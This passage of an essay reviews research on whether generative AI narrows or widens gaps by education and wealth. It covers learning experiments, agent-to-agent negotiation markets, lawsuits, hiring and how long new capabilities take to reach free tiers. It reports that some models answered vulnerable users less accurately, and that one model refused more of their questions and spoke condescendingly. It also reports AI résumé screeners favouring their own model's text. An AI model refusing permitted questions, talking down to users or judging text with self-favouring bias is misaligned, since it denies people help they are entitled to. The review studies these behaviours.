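Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, ran the most direct test. In late 2025 they recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 for an online business task. Each participant got an email from a fictional boss about a problem in a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to study a short report with a chart and a table, then write a reply that explained the problem and proposed a solution. About half, chosen at random, could use an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1. Good answers earned up to about $18 in gift cards.

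The less educated group had finished secondary school but less than half of any further degree, while the more educated group had completed more than half of one. An AI model graded the replies, two-thirds for content and one-third for writing. Two economics students marked a tenth of the replies by hand, without knowing who had used AI, and their grades correlated above .9 with the model's.

After sending the reply, everyone answered follow-up questions without the assistant. They explained the cause of the problem again, interpreted the chart and recalled a fact from the report. The table gives average scores in standard deviations, relative to the average for less educated people who had no AI.

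| | No AI during the task | AI during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Task, less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| Task, more educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| **Gap in the task** | **0.55** | **0.14** |
| Follow-up, less educated | 0 | 0.17 |
| Follow-up, more educated | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| **Gap in the follow-up** | **0.30** | **0.20** |

Both groups did better on the task with AI, but the less educated group gained more, which closed about three-quarters of the gap between them. Less educated people with AI also did far better than more educated people without it. The estimate of the remaining gap, 0.14, is imprecise (95% confidence interval about −0.03 to 0.31), so the true gap could be zero or more than half of what it was without AI.

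A ceiling effect may explain a little of the narrowing, since 21% of the more educated group and 13% of the less educated group scored at least 9.75 out of 10 with AI.

The task was also well suited to the assistant. Cruces and colleagues had loaded the report into it beforehand, so participants didn't have to work out what background it needed, and one sensible request could produce most of a good reply. By contrast, a tenant who asks about a deposit has to know which facts to include. Everyone in the sample also had at least a school diploma, so the experiment provides little evidence about the least educated.

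### What people keep once the AI is gone

The knowledge-gap hypothesis is about what people know, so the follow-up questions test it more directly than the task does. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on these questions than those who had not, compared with 1.24 higher on the task. The whole improvement on the follow-up questions came from the one about the cause of the problem. On the two multiple-choice questions, earlier use of AI made no difference for either education group.

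The gap in the follow-up fell from 0.30 to 0.20, but the change was not statistically significant (p = .40). Its confidence interval includes both the gap disappearing and the gap growing by over 40%. The experiment shows that AI can bring less educated people's work much closer to that of more educated people, but not whether it does the same for their knowledge.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered more for the follow-up than for the task. Cruces and colleagues compared two groups who asked for help with most of the task, one that spent a long time on it and one that finished quickly. The slower group's replies scored 1.88 and the faster group's 1.97, which is about equally good. In the follow-up, the slower group scored 0.73 and the faster group 0.07. People who took their time but asked for little help scored 0.49. Participants chose their own pace, so some of the difference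 may come from the kind of person who works slowly, though it remained after the researchers adjusted for education, age and work experience.

Some of the learning gain from using AI may last at least a week. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States twice, a week apart. The students had 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. The researchers let a random half use AI and gave them a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o. On a test straight afterwards, without AI, these students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that lead was borderline significant (p = .068).

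Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in the best-rated essays, but a week later, writing without it, they did no better than students who had never had it. Those who mostly asked it to explain things kept a lead on the test. This contrast fits the Argentine results, but it is based on very few people. Of the roughly 70 students who used the ChatGPT account, only about six (9%) used it purely to do the work.

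Everyone in this experiment attended the same college, so it can't compare education groups. Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations in unaided tests. One study they cite, by David Autor and colleagues, does compare people by experience. It found that working with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones.

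Pupils who use AI can also learn less. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county over 30 months and compared those who took up AI with those who never did. Six months after starting, AI users scored 18% higher on homework and 20% lower on closed-book exams. Most of the drop in exam scores was among the roughly 80% of users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, probably because AI did it for them. Scores dropped little among users who spent as long on homework as other pupils.

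High achievers lost more than the rest. AI may therefore have narrowed the gap between strong and weak pupils by setting both back, as the 1959 newspaper strike may have done with readers. But pupils chose whether and when to use AI, and losing interest in school might have led some both to start using it for homework and to do worse in exams.

### Learning about public affairs

Some trials cover public affairs, as the original hypothesis did. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 1,147 people in the UK used either a chatbot or a search engine to research two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Before and after the research, they rated how much they agreed with true and false statements on all four topics.

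Research made people better at telling true statements from false ones, and chatbots and search seemed about equally effective. Chatbot users finished in about 18 minutes, two minutes sooner than search users. The results are too imprecise to support Luettgau and colleagues' description of the difference in learning as practically zero. They had decided in advance to treat anything within 0.05 of zero as negligible, but their interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The effect of doing research at all was 0.26, so chatbots could have been anywhere from a third less effective than search to 50% more effective.

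Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found a similar result in two nationally representative US experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help, and generally about as much as people who used Google.

These trials compare tools, so they don't directly test the hypothesis, which is about differences between people. In the German field experiment on search, better-educated participants gained more, apparently because they were better at navigating the results. If that explanation is right, repeating the experiment with a chatbot, which removes that step, should produce a smaller gap in learning between more and less educated participants, even if the average person learns as much from a chatbot as from search.

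### Is skill with AI a separate ability?

Schooling may be the wrong factor to examine. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineers, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, while the other could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam, compared with 48% for the other group. The comparison is less reliable because more students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT (20 against 9).

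Students benefited more from ChatGPT if they had a high level of what Anand and Idan call AI Interaction Competence, the ability to write precise prompts, check and filter the answers, and refine the request. Beginners gained the most if they had this skill and much less if they didn't. Students with high grades did not benefit more than students with low grades, and prior knowledge made no significant difference.

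The weak point is the measure of the skill, which Anand and Idan describe in two incompatible ways. They list it among the survey's self-assessments, but in the results they write that they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to assess it. If it was a self-assessment, it may partly measure confidence. Another problem is that the exam was about language models, and someone who is good at using them may also find it easier to learn about them.

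The skill correlated .46 with measured performance, so the two shared about a fifth of their variation (.46² = .21). This is consistent with a separate ability, but also with a noisy measure of general ability. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) offers better evidence. It compares how well people solve problems alone and with an AI model, and finds that the ability to work with AI is separable from the ability to solve problems alone. Both abilities contributed substantially to how well people did with AI.

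Good collaborators seem to stand out for their theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes or wants. People who were better at this got better answers from the AI, while people who were better at solving problems alone did not. This makes sense if a good prompt depends on noticing what the AI has not been told. For example, a tenant might realise that they haven't told the assistant which country the flat is in.

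As in Argentina, weaker problem-solvers gained most, and the skill gap shrank by about 59%. The average boost from GPT-4o was only nominally higher than from Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model. On problems like these, improving how people worked with either model would probably have helped more than moving everyone to the better one.

A tool that doesn't favour people with prior knowledge may still not help others catch up. In Anand and Idan's study, among students without ChatGPT, those who knew least at the start improved most, as expected, since they had the most left to learn. With ChatGPT, students at different levels improved by more similar amounts, and those who knew least seemed to get no extra benefit from it. This comparison is exploratory, but if it holds, ChatGPT raised the average while reducing how much the students who started behind caught up.

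Beginners' scores were also about 47% more spread out with ChatGPT than without it. Anand and Idan gave some of the beginners with ChatGPT a one-off list of the essential topics and the order in which to study them. These students averaged 45%, compared with 38% for beginners who had ChatGPT but no list, and their scores varied less. The list helped most among students with little skill in using AI. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. The benefit of the list was only weakly significant, but it is plausible, because a beginner's main difficulty with a chatbot is often knowing what to ask next.

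### When the same AI widens a gap

*Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten experiments and natural experiments that compare stronger and weaker performers in the same job. AI narrowed the gap between them in seven, including those on legal work, customer support and consulting. It widened the gap in investment analysis, in a university debating competition and among entrepreneurs.

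*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, reports a five-month experiment with 640 small business owners in Kenya. A randomly chosen group got a business assistant that used GPT-4. The assistant had no clear average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with it, while those whose businesses had been doing well may have done over 15% better.

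The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, so skill in asking doesn't explain the result. They differed in which advice they followed. If an assistant suggests both lower prices and a new supplier, someone needs some knowledge of the business to see which will help and which will lose money.

The Argentine task required much less of this. The report contained the cause of the problem, so participants could check the assistant's diagnosis against it, and a reply that was mostly the assistant's work could still score well. By contrast, a shopkeeper who lowers prices may wait weeks to find out whether it worked, and even then can't be sure what caused the change in sales. Debaters can't just hand in what the AI wrote, because they have to deliver the argument and answer an opponent.

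Benzell and Myers offer a simple model of why results differ. A job consists of two tasks, and in one version a worker's output is the square root of the product of their skills at the two. The AI can do only the first task, and workers use it only if it is better at that task than they are. In an example with invented numbers, the weaker worker has skills of 1 at the first task and 4 at the second, and the stronger worker has 4 and 9.

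| AI's skill at the first task | Weaker worker's output | Stronger worker's output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 25 | 10 | 15 | 5 |

At first the AI helps only the weaker worker, so the difference in output shrinks. Once the AI is better than both workers at the first task, they both use it, and their outputs differ only because of their skill at the second task. Each improvement in the AI then adds more to the stronger worker's output, so the difference grows, although the ratio stays at 1.5. If the first task is writing an explanation and the second is judging whether it is right, the same experiment could show AI narrowing the gap when run with an early model and widening it when run with a later one.

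Benzell and Myers assume that workers use the AI only where it is better than they are, so nobody can lose in their model. The weaker Kenyan businesses did lose, so some owners must have trusted advice that was worse than their own judgement. Benzell and Myers acknowledge that their assumption fails in such cases.

### Different answers from the same model

Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT tested whether people using the same model get the same answers from it. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 questions about science and common misconceptions, and put a short biography of the user before each question. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin.

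The three models tested answered less accurately when a user's biography described someone with less education or a non-native speaker of English, according to MIT News' *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer nearly 11% of these users' questions, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. When it refused less educated users, its language was condescending or mocking 43.7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users.

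These models date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have replaced them several times since. People also rarely describe their schooling before asking a science question. But an assistant with memory can pick up the same information over months of conversation, so the test is worth repeating on the models that free and paying users have now.

*Prompt Privilege in Large Language Models* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model answers worse when someone words a question less well. The researchers had GPT-5.5 rewrite medical exam questions in the style of people with low literacy, everyday users and educated users. A fourth version kept the original question and added instructions to reason carefully, as an expert in prompting might. GPT-5.4-mini then answered all the versions.

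The model answered 82.4% of questions correctly in the low-literacy version, 82.7% in the everyday version, 82.9% in the educated version and 83.4% with the expert instructions. Only the difference between the lowest and highest figures was statistically significant, and with ten comparisons, one significant result could easily be due to chance. When software rewrote each question before it reached the model, that difference halved to 0.5 percentage points.

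For this model, then, plain or clumsy wording does little harm to the answers. Missing information probably matters more. Jin and colleagues kept every relevant medical fact in all the versions, but a real patient may not mention a drug they take or when a pain began. In Argentina, the more educated participants did give the assistant more detailed instructions. Software that clarifies vague questions can't supply a symptom the patient left out.

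### From access to judgement?

Morisco claims that the gap now lies in how people judge answers, with better-educated people judging them more critically. The argument starts from the fact that earlier media mostly delivered information that someone else had already produced, while AI produces it on request, often without a source the user can identify.

The Kenyan experiment is the best support for Morisco's claim, because owners who got similar advice did better or worse depending on what they did with it. But it compared strong and weak businesses, not more and less educated people. Anand and Idan's results also fit the idea that judgement matters, because checking answers is part of the skill they describe. Their results fit less well with the idea that judgement goes with academic success, since good grades did not predict who gained.

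Cruces and colleagues come closest to testing the claim about education. Less educated participants were 10 percentage points more likely to paste the AI's text into their reply unchanged, as Morisco would expect. But among people with access to the assistant, similar shares of the less educated (21%) and more educated (24%) groups asked for a lot of help and finished quickly. Copying is also not always poor judgement, since the professionals in Merali's business experiment made the strongest models' drafts worse by editing them.

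Relying directly on an answer does harm when the answer is wrong, and the assistant had few chances to be badly wrong in the Argentine task. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* includes a second dataset in which people received AI advice but could not discuss it. The advice did not help them on questions the AI got wrong. As models make fewer mistakes, uncritical users will be harmed less often, but they will also have less practice at noticing mistakes.

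Morisco's premise that access now matters less holds only if people use the tools. *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) cites Eurostat figures showing that in the EU in 2025, 48.7% of people with a high level of education had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 22.4% of those with a low level. In the Argentine experiment, where the assistant was already on the page and came with a short tutorial, 86% of the more educated group and 81% of the less educated group used it.

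## When a better model wins at someone else's expense

Some of what people learn from an AI assistant, such as what a diagnosis means, leaves nobody else worse off. But any money a tenant wins back in a dispute over a deposit comes from the landlord, and the tenant's advantage shrinks if the landlord gets the same assistant. Bargaining, lawsuits, trading and competitions for a fixed number of jobs or grants all work partly like this.

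Few situations are purely competitive or purely free of competition. A patient may use what they have learned to get a scarce appointment ahead of someone else, while a tenant and a landlord may both gain from an agreement that keeps them out of court. An advantage also isn't unfair just because someone else loses by it. If the landlord had no right to keep the deposit and already has a lawyer, a better assistant for the tenant corrects an imbalance.

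### Anthropic's marketplace

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when people with stronger models bargain with people who have weaker ones. In December 2025, the company set up a one-week market for 69 employees in San Francisco and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their AI agent should negotiate. The agents then listed items, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

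Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know what distinguished the versions. One of the all-Opus markets was the real one. Agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

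| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | .001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 points higher | .057 |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher | .030 |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower | .015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (1 to 7) | 0.22 higher | .38 |

The median price was $12 and the mean $20.05, so each price effect was about a fifth of the median or an eighth of the mean. Some differences were much larger. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus offered a lab-grown ruby at $60, attracted several bidders and sold it for $65, while Haiku offered it at $40 and sold it for $35.

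The price estimates compare the same item across markets, so they don't depend on who owned better things. But the agents chose whom to deal with, and Anthropic acknowledges that the estimates may overstate Opus's effect on prices if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

The two price effects show how positional the advantage was. Anthropic's statistical model adds them together, which gives these prices for the same item, relative to a deal between two Haiku agents:

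| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku seller** | $0 | −$2.45 |
| **Opus seller** | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

Each side does better with Opus, whichever model the other side uses. But when both have it, the price is only 23 cents from where it started. If both had paid for the upgrade, they would have spent money and ended up with almost the same price. They might still benefit in other ways, such as better agents finding deals that weaker ones miss. The experiment can't show how many of the two extra deals were new rather than made at the expense of Haiku users.

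People with Haiku didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. That split is compatible with nobody being able to tell the difference, but with so few people, the true share who would prefer their Opus results could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%.

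Participants also saw their results from all four markets before they answered. A real customer sees only one price, so is even less likely to notice that a better agent would have got a lower one.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. In this market, at least, people couldn't make up for a weaker model by asking it to be tougher.

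The participants were volunteers from one company, trading small sums with colleagues, and some had asked their agents to be nice. Anthropic sells both models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the more expensive one wins. The experiment also compared Anthropic's largest and smallest models of the time, a wider gap than exists between some plans.

### Buyers, sellers and mistakes

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Nine models negotiated over 50 products, including cars, homes and electronics. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across selling models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buying models when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

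The researchers also compared unequal pairs with a pair in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, played both sides. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, while weaker sellers took in 7% to 14% less.

The retail price probably explains much of this. Two strong agents agreed on an average discount of only about 6%, so a weak buyer who paid the full retail price would lose little. A weak seller could accept a much lower price, even one at or below the wholesale cost. The sellers' losses are also larger than the percentages suggest, because they are percentages of the price, not the profit. If an item costs the seller $70 wholesale and two strong agents would agree on $94, a 14% lower price cuts the seller's profit from $24 to about $11.

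*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied contracts between a supplier and a buyer who knows more about customer demand. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and GPT-5-mini earned $680 when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 sellers kept about 65% of the joint profit and GPT-5-mini sellers about 48%, which puts the total at roughly $1,430 in both cases. The better model's extra $251 therefore came almost entirely from the buyer's share.

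Better models can also increase the two sides' combined profit. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the weakest group achieved 91% of the best possible joint profit and the strongest 99%. Both sides can share this part of the benefit, so it doesn't depend on having a better model than the other side.

Some losses came from simple mistakes. The weakest group accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, even though the instructions forbade it. The strongest group never did. Zhu and colleagues also found that some buyers paid more than the retail price, often after revealing their budget to the seller. Ordinary software that checks each deal against a limit could prevent many such losses without a better model.

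Paying for a company's strongest model does not guarantee a better deal either. Liang and Xu had the top models of three companies negotiate with each other. As sellers, Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% of the joint profit, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 kept 43% and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27%. The instructions mattered even more, and a company can set its own agent's instructions for free. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini negotiated, the buyer's share ranged from about 26% to 67%, depending on how costly the two sides' instructions made delay.

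Two other studies cast doubt on a simple link between a model's general ability and how well it bargains. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that better models did not negotiate better. But they tested only four small OpenAI models, each bargaining with itself, so they couldn't see whether a better model would beat a worse one.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave agents information about what the other side wanted. The agents understood the information but did not reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the result. The ruby fits this pattern, since Opus opened $20 higher than Haiku.

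### What a weaker agent costs a buyer

A household can compare these losses with the price of a better plan. Suppose its free agent is weak, every seller it deals with has a strong agent, and a plan costing $20 a month, or $240 a year, would give the household a strong one too. Suppose also that the weak agent overpays by the same percentage on everything it negotiates. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that percentage is about 2% for the weaker buyers, and Anthropic's suggest about 12% ($2.45 out of $20.05).

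| Negotiated purchases in a year | Loss at 2% | Loss at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $20 | $120 |
| $3,000 | $60 | $360 |
| $12,000 | $240 | $1,440 |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $6,000 |

The plan pays for itself once a buyer negotiates $12,000 of purchases a year at the lower rate, or $2,000 at the higher rate. For a $100-a-month plan, those thresholds are $60,000 and $10,000. The lower rate probably suits new goods with a known retail price, and the higher rate suits second-hand goods, where nobody is sure what the price should be.

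Most households negotiate the price of very little they buy, because supermarkets and online shops set their prices. Few people would currently recover the cost of a subscription through negotiation, but that would change if agents made haggling common.

The loss grows with spending, while the subscription costs everyone the same, so richer households have more reason to pay. Sellers have even more reason, since a shop with $500,000 a year in negotiated sales would lose $35,000 if a weak agent brought in 7% less. Almost any shop would buy the better model to avoid that loss, and its customers would often face a stronger agent than their own. Competition protects customers somewhat, because even a weak agent can ask another shop for its price.

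### Trading when ChatGPT is down

Financial markets provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. During ChatGPT outages, researchers can see how trading changes while many investors are without it.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that stock trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies that had just released news. This suggests that many investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. The paper also found that trading with AI made stock prices more informative in the long run. More accurate prices can help people who never use AI, so even in trading, not all of the gains come at someone else's expense.

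Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Asset Management*, found that hedge funds that relied heavily on ChatGPT earned 3 to 5 percentage points a year more, after adjusting for risk, than funds that relied on it little. They estimated each fund's reliance by having ChatGPT answer questions about companies from conference call transcripts, then checking how well its answers explained the fund's trades beyond ordinary financial data. The difference in returns was smaller when ChatGPT had more outages, which makes it more likely that ChatGPT was part of the cause.

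Large, active hedge funds and hedge funds with staff skilled in AI gained, while small or passive hedge funds and other investment companies saw no significant gain. They could all have used ChatGPT, so the gap came from how well they could turn access into results rather than from price. The benefit also depends largely on having an edge over other investors, because they can't all do better than the market average.

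ChatGPT may have helped small investors trade more like professionals. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports that small investors' trades began to follow AI assessments of the news almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, and did so less during outages. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices, had already traded that way for years. The university's researchers think short sellers had earlier access to machine learning, though good analysts may have reached the same conclusions without it. The change in small investors' trading doesn't show that they earned more.

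*AIDA* (2026) found that bots that profit from price differences and other people's pending orders in cryptocurrency markets kept trading at close to their usual rate during AI outages. The results rule out a drop of much more than a tenth. The bots probably run on finished code that doesn't call a language model for each trade.

None of these studies measures what a paid plan adds over a free one. An outage can take ChatGPT away from free users and subscribers alike, so it shows only the effect of using ChatGPT at all.

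### More lawsuits, but few wins

In court, one side's gain is often the other's loss, and AI seems to have helped more people sue without a lawyer. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) found that the share of US federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding cases brought by prisoners, rose from about 11% before 2023 to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs. It was concentrated in simpler cases, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and barely appeared in complex ones, such as patent disputes.

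Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the study can't prove AI caused the rise. Shah and Levy agree that their evidence is descriptive, though they find it hard to explain the rise without AI. In a separate sample of complaints, many of them written by lawyers, a detector flagged AI text in 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026.

Self-represented people are filing more cases, but their chance of winning has not improved. Among cases resolved within six months, they won outright less than 1% of the time, both before and after AI became common. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy said it was therefore unclear whether people were getting substantively more access to justice.

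But wins may be too narrow a measure. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23% of these cases, and clear losses for self-represented people fell from 19% to 13%. A tenant who settles for half the deposit has gained something, but court records rarely show how much.

In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) inferred from the style of legal complaints which ones were written with AI. Those complaints cited more legal sources, but courts dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the others. AI may have made weak cases look stronger to the people bringing them, or people with weak cases, whom no lawyer would represent, may have been more likely to use AI. The study can't separate these explanations.

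A lawsuit can be expensive for the other side even if it fails. In Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, one lawyer said that some self-represented opponents now answered her filings within an hour, and that these cases cost far more than typical ones.

The number of court filings, orders and other events recorded in the first six months of a case also rose, by 38% in self-represented cases (from 16.9 before AI to 23.3 in mid-2025) and by 23% in cases where both parties had lawyers. Shah and Levy warn of a possible arms race, in which each side files more because the other does. Their figures don't show whether this is happening, because they compare different cases rather than the two sides of the same case.

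These studies don't compare price tiers either. A person suing with a free assistant may face a law firm that pays for specialised AI tools, but the studies don't record which model either party used.

### Competing for jobs and grants

Job applications show how an advantage can shrink as others catch up. The hiring site Freelancer.com gave some of its workers an AI tool that wrote cover letters. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that the tool made letters match the job description more closely. Before it was introduced, applicants with closely matched letters were more likely to hear back. Afterwards, the correlation between a close match and hearing back fell by 52%, and employers gave more weight to applicants' work histories.

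That may have made newcomers worse off than before. A careful letter had been one way for people with little experience to stand out, and an assistant can't give them the work history they lack.

When an employer uses AI to screen applications, the most expensive model may not be the best one to write them with. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested AI screeners on 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. The screeners preferred their own versions to the originals in 67% to 82% of cases. Candidates who used the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, according to a summary of that study in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026). Applicants usually can't know which model an employer uses, so this advantage is partly luck.

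Research grants come from a limited budget, so one team's success leaves less for the others. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined proposals from two large US universities. At the National Institutes of Health, a researcher's proposals were about 4 percentage points more likely to get funding when they showed heavy use of AI than when they showed little. The paper found no significant link at the National Science Foundation.

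Comparing proposals by the same researcher rules out the explanation that better researchers use more AI. But a researcher may put more work of every kind into some proposals than others, so AI may not have caused the difference. If it did, the advantage should shrink as more applicants use AI, unless the proposals get better.

### Agentic inequality

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, propose a framework for advantages of this sort. They argue that what people can get from agents depends on three things:

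- **Availability:** whether a person can get and use an agent at all, given its price, the law, the language it works in and the skills it requires.
- **Quality:** how intelligent, fast and reliable the agent is, which outside tools and data it can use, and how it tends to behave.
- **Quantity:** how many agents a person can run at once.

According to Sharp and colleagues, agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. People can delegate work to them on a large scale, which is more like directing a workforce than using a better tool. Agents can also compete directly with each other, so a contest between two people may become a contest between their agents.

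Quality has the best evidence of the three, from the negotiation experiments. These also suggest that an agent's behavior can matter as much as its intelligence. For example, Qwen3-Max was a very capable model but conceded easily when selling.

It is plausible that people who can run more agents have an advantage over those with fewer, but this is mostly untested in contests between people. A landlord with 1,000 flats could have an agent contest every deposit, while each tenant has one dispute and one agent. A company could also send so many comments to a public consultation that officials overlook everyone else's. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which groups of agents did better on hard tasks, but that research doesn't show what happens to a rival who has fewer agents. They describe automated negotiation and large-scale delegation as largely unmeasured.

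Many other concerns in the debate are reasonable but remain predictions. Sharp and colleagues suggest that wealthy people could use premium agents to get better results from health services or the courts, and that early advantages could lead to further ones. Companies with early access to restricted models might gain in similar ways.

Sharp and colleagues also describe forces that could narrow the gap. The cost of running models is falling, and companies have a reason to offer cheap basic agents to attract users. If better models bring smaller and smaller improvements on everyday tasks, a basic agent may be good enough for most of them. Several weaker agents can sometimes outperform one stronger agent, though the advantage shrinks if the weaker agents are too alike. Agents that fill in forms and claim benefits could help poorer people most, because paperwork is a greater burden for them.

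Agents could also help people against large companies. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users. Someone whose agent compares every seller's price no longer depends on the order in which one website lists the sellers. On this view, a consumer may be better off with a fairly weak agent than with none, even when the seller's agent is stronger.

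The same paper mentions a proposal to certify agents, so that people could have theirs deal only with agents of similar ability. That might work in a market like Anthropic's, where each person had 68 others to trade with. It would help less when someone needs a refund from the only airline that serves their town.

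## How long the best models stay out of general reach

The access lag is the time a new capability takes to reach a cheaper or free tier. It matters as much as the gap between tiers on any one day. A landlord with a better assistant than the tenant keeps that advantage until the tenant gets one as good, and by then the landlord may have something better. Part of the lag comes from price, because companies wait until a capability is cheap enough to give away. The rest comes from companies or governments deciding who may use a model at all.

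### How a lag becomes a gap

Suppose the best model gains g points a month on some scale of ability, and the free model is as capable as the best model was L months earlier. If the best model starts at S, then after t months it scores S + gt and the free model scores S + g(t − L). The gap between them stays constant at g × L points.

The table uses invented numbers. The best model gains 10 points a month, the lag is six months, and a model needs 120 points to answer a certain question well.

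| Month | Best model | Free model | Gap | Who gets a good answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60 | Nobody |
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 60 | Subscribers |
| 8 | 180 | 120 | 60 | Everyone |
| 14 | 240 | 180 | 60 | Everyone |

Subscribers get a good answer in month 2 and free users get one in month 8, after which both groups have it. The wait equals the lag between the tiers, however fast the models improve. In a negotiation, no fixed level of ability is good enough. If the price depends on how far one side's agent is ahead of the other's, the free user does as badly in month 14 as in month 0.

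That holds only while extra ability still improves the outcome, and contests can have ceiling effects too. A dispute over a deposit may depend on a few pages of law, and once both assistants can find every argument in them, a 60-point lead makes little difference.

The gap can grow even when the lag gets shorter. If progress doubled from 10 to 20 points a month while the lag fell from six months to four, the gap would grow from 60 points to 80. The company could still truthfully say that free users were getting new abilities sooner than before.

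At any moment, subscribers in this example have a 60-point band of questions to themselves. As models improve, the band moves up to harder questions, which fewer people ask. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Sol, the cheaper model, is for everyday work, and Astra is for the hardest projects.

### The lag set by price

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate how quickly the lowest cost of reaching a given score falls on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. On average, it falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline is fastest just after a score is first reached, at 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), and slows to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) after two years. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance,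 until competition and better technology bring the price down.

In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Luna became ChatGPT's free model in August 2026, so free users had a model of that level within about a year and a half, or sooner if an earlier free model had already reached it.

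Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites token prices falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. For two mathematics tests, it cites costs falling by factors of 24.5 and 3.2 a year.

If a capability has to become k times cheaper before a company will give it away, and its cost falls by a factor of r each year, the lag before it becomes free is ln k ÷ ln r years.

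| How much cheaper it has to get | Lag at 13-fold a year | Lag at 75-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
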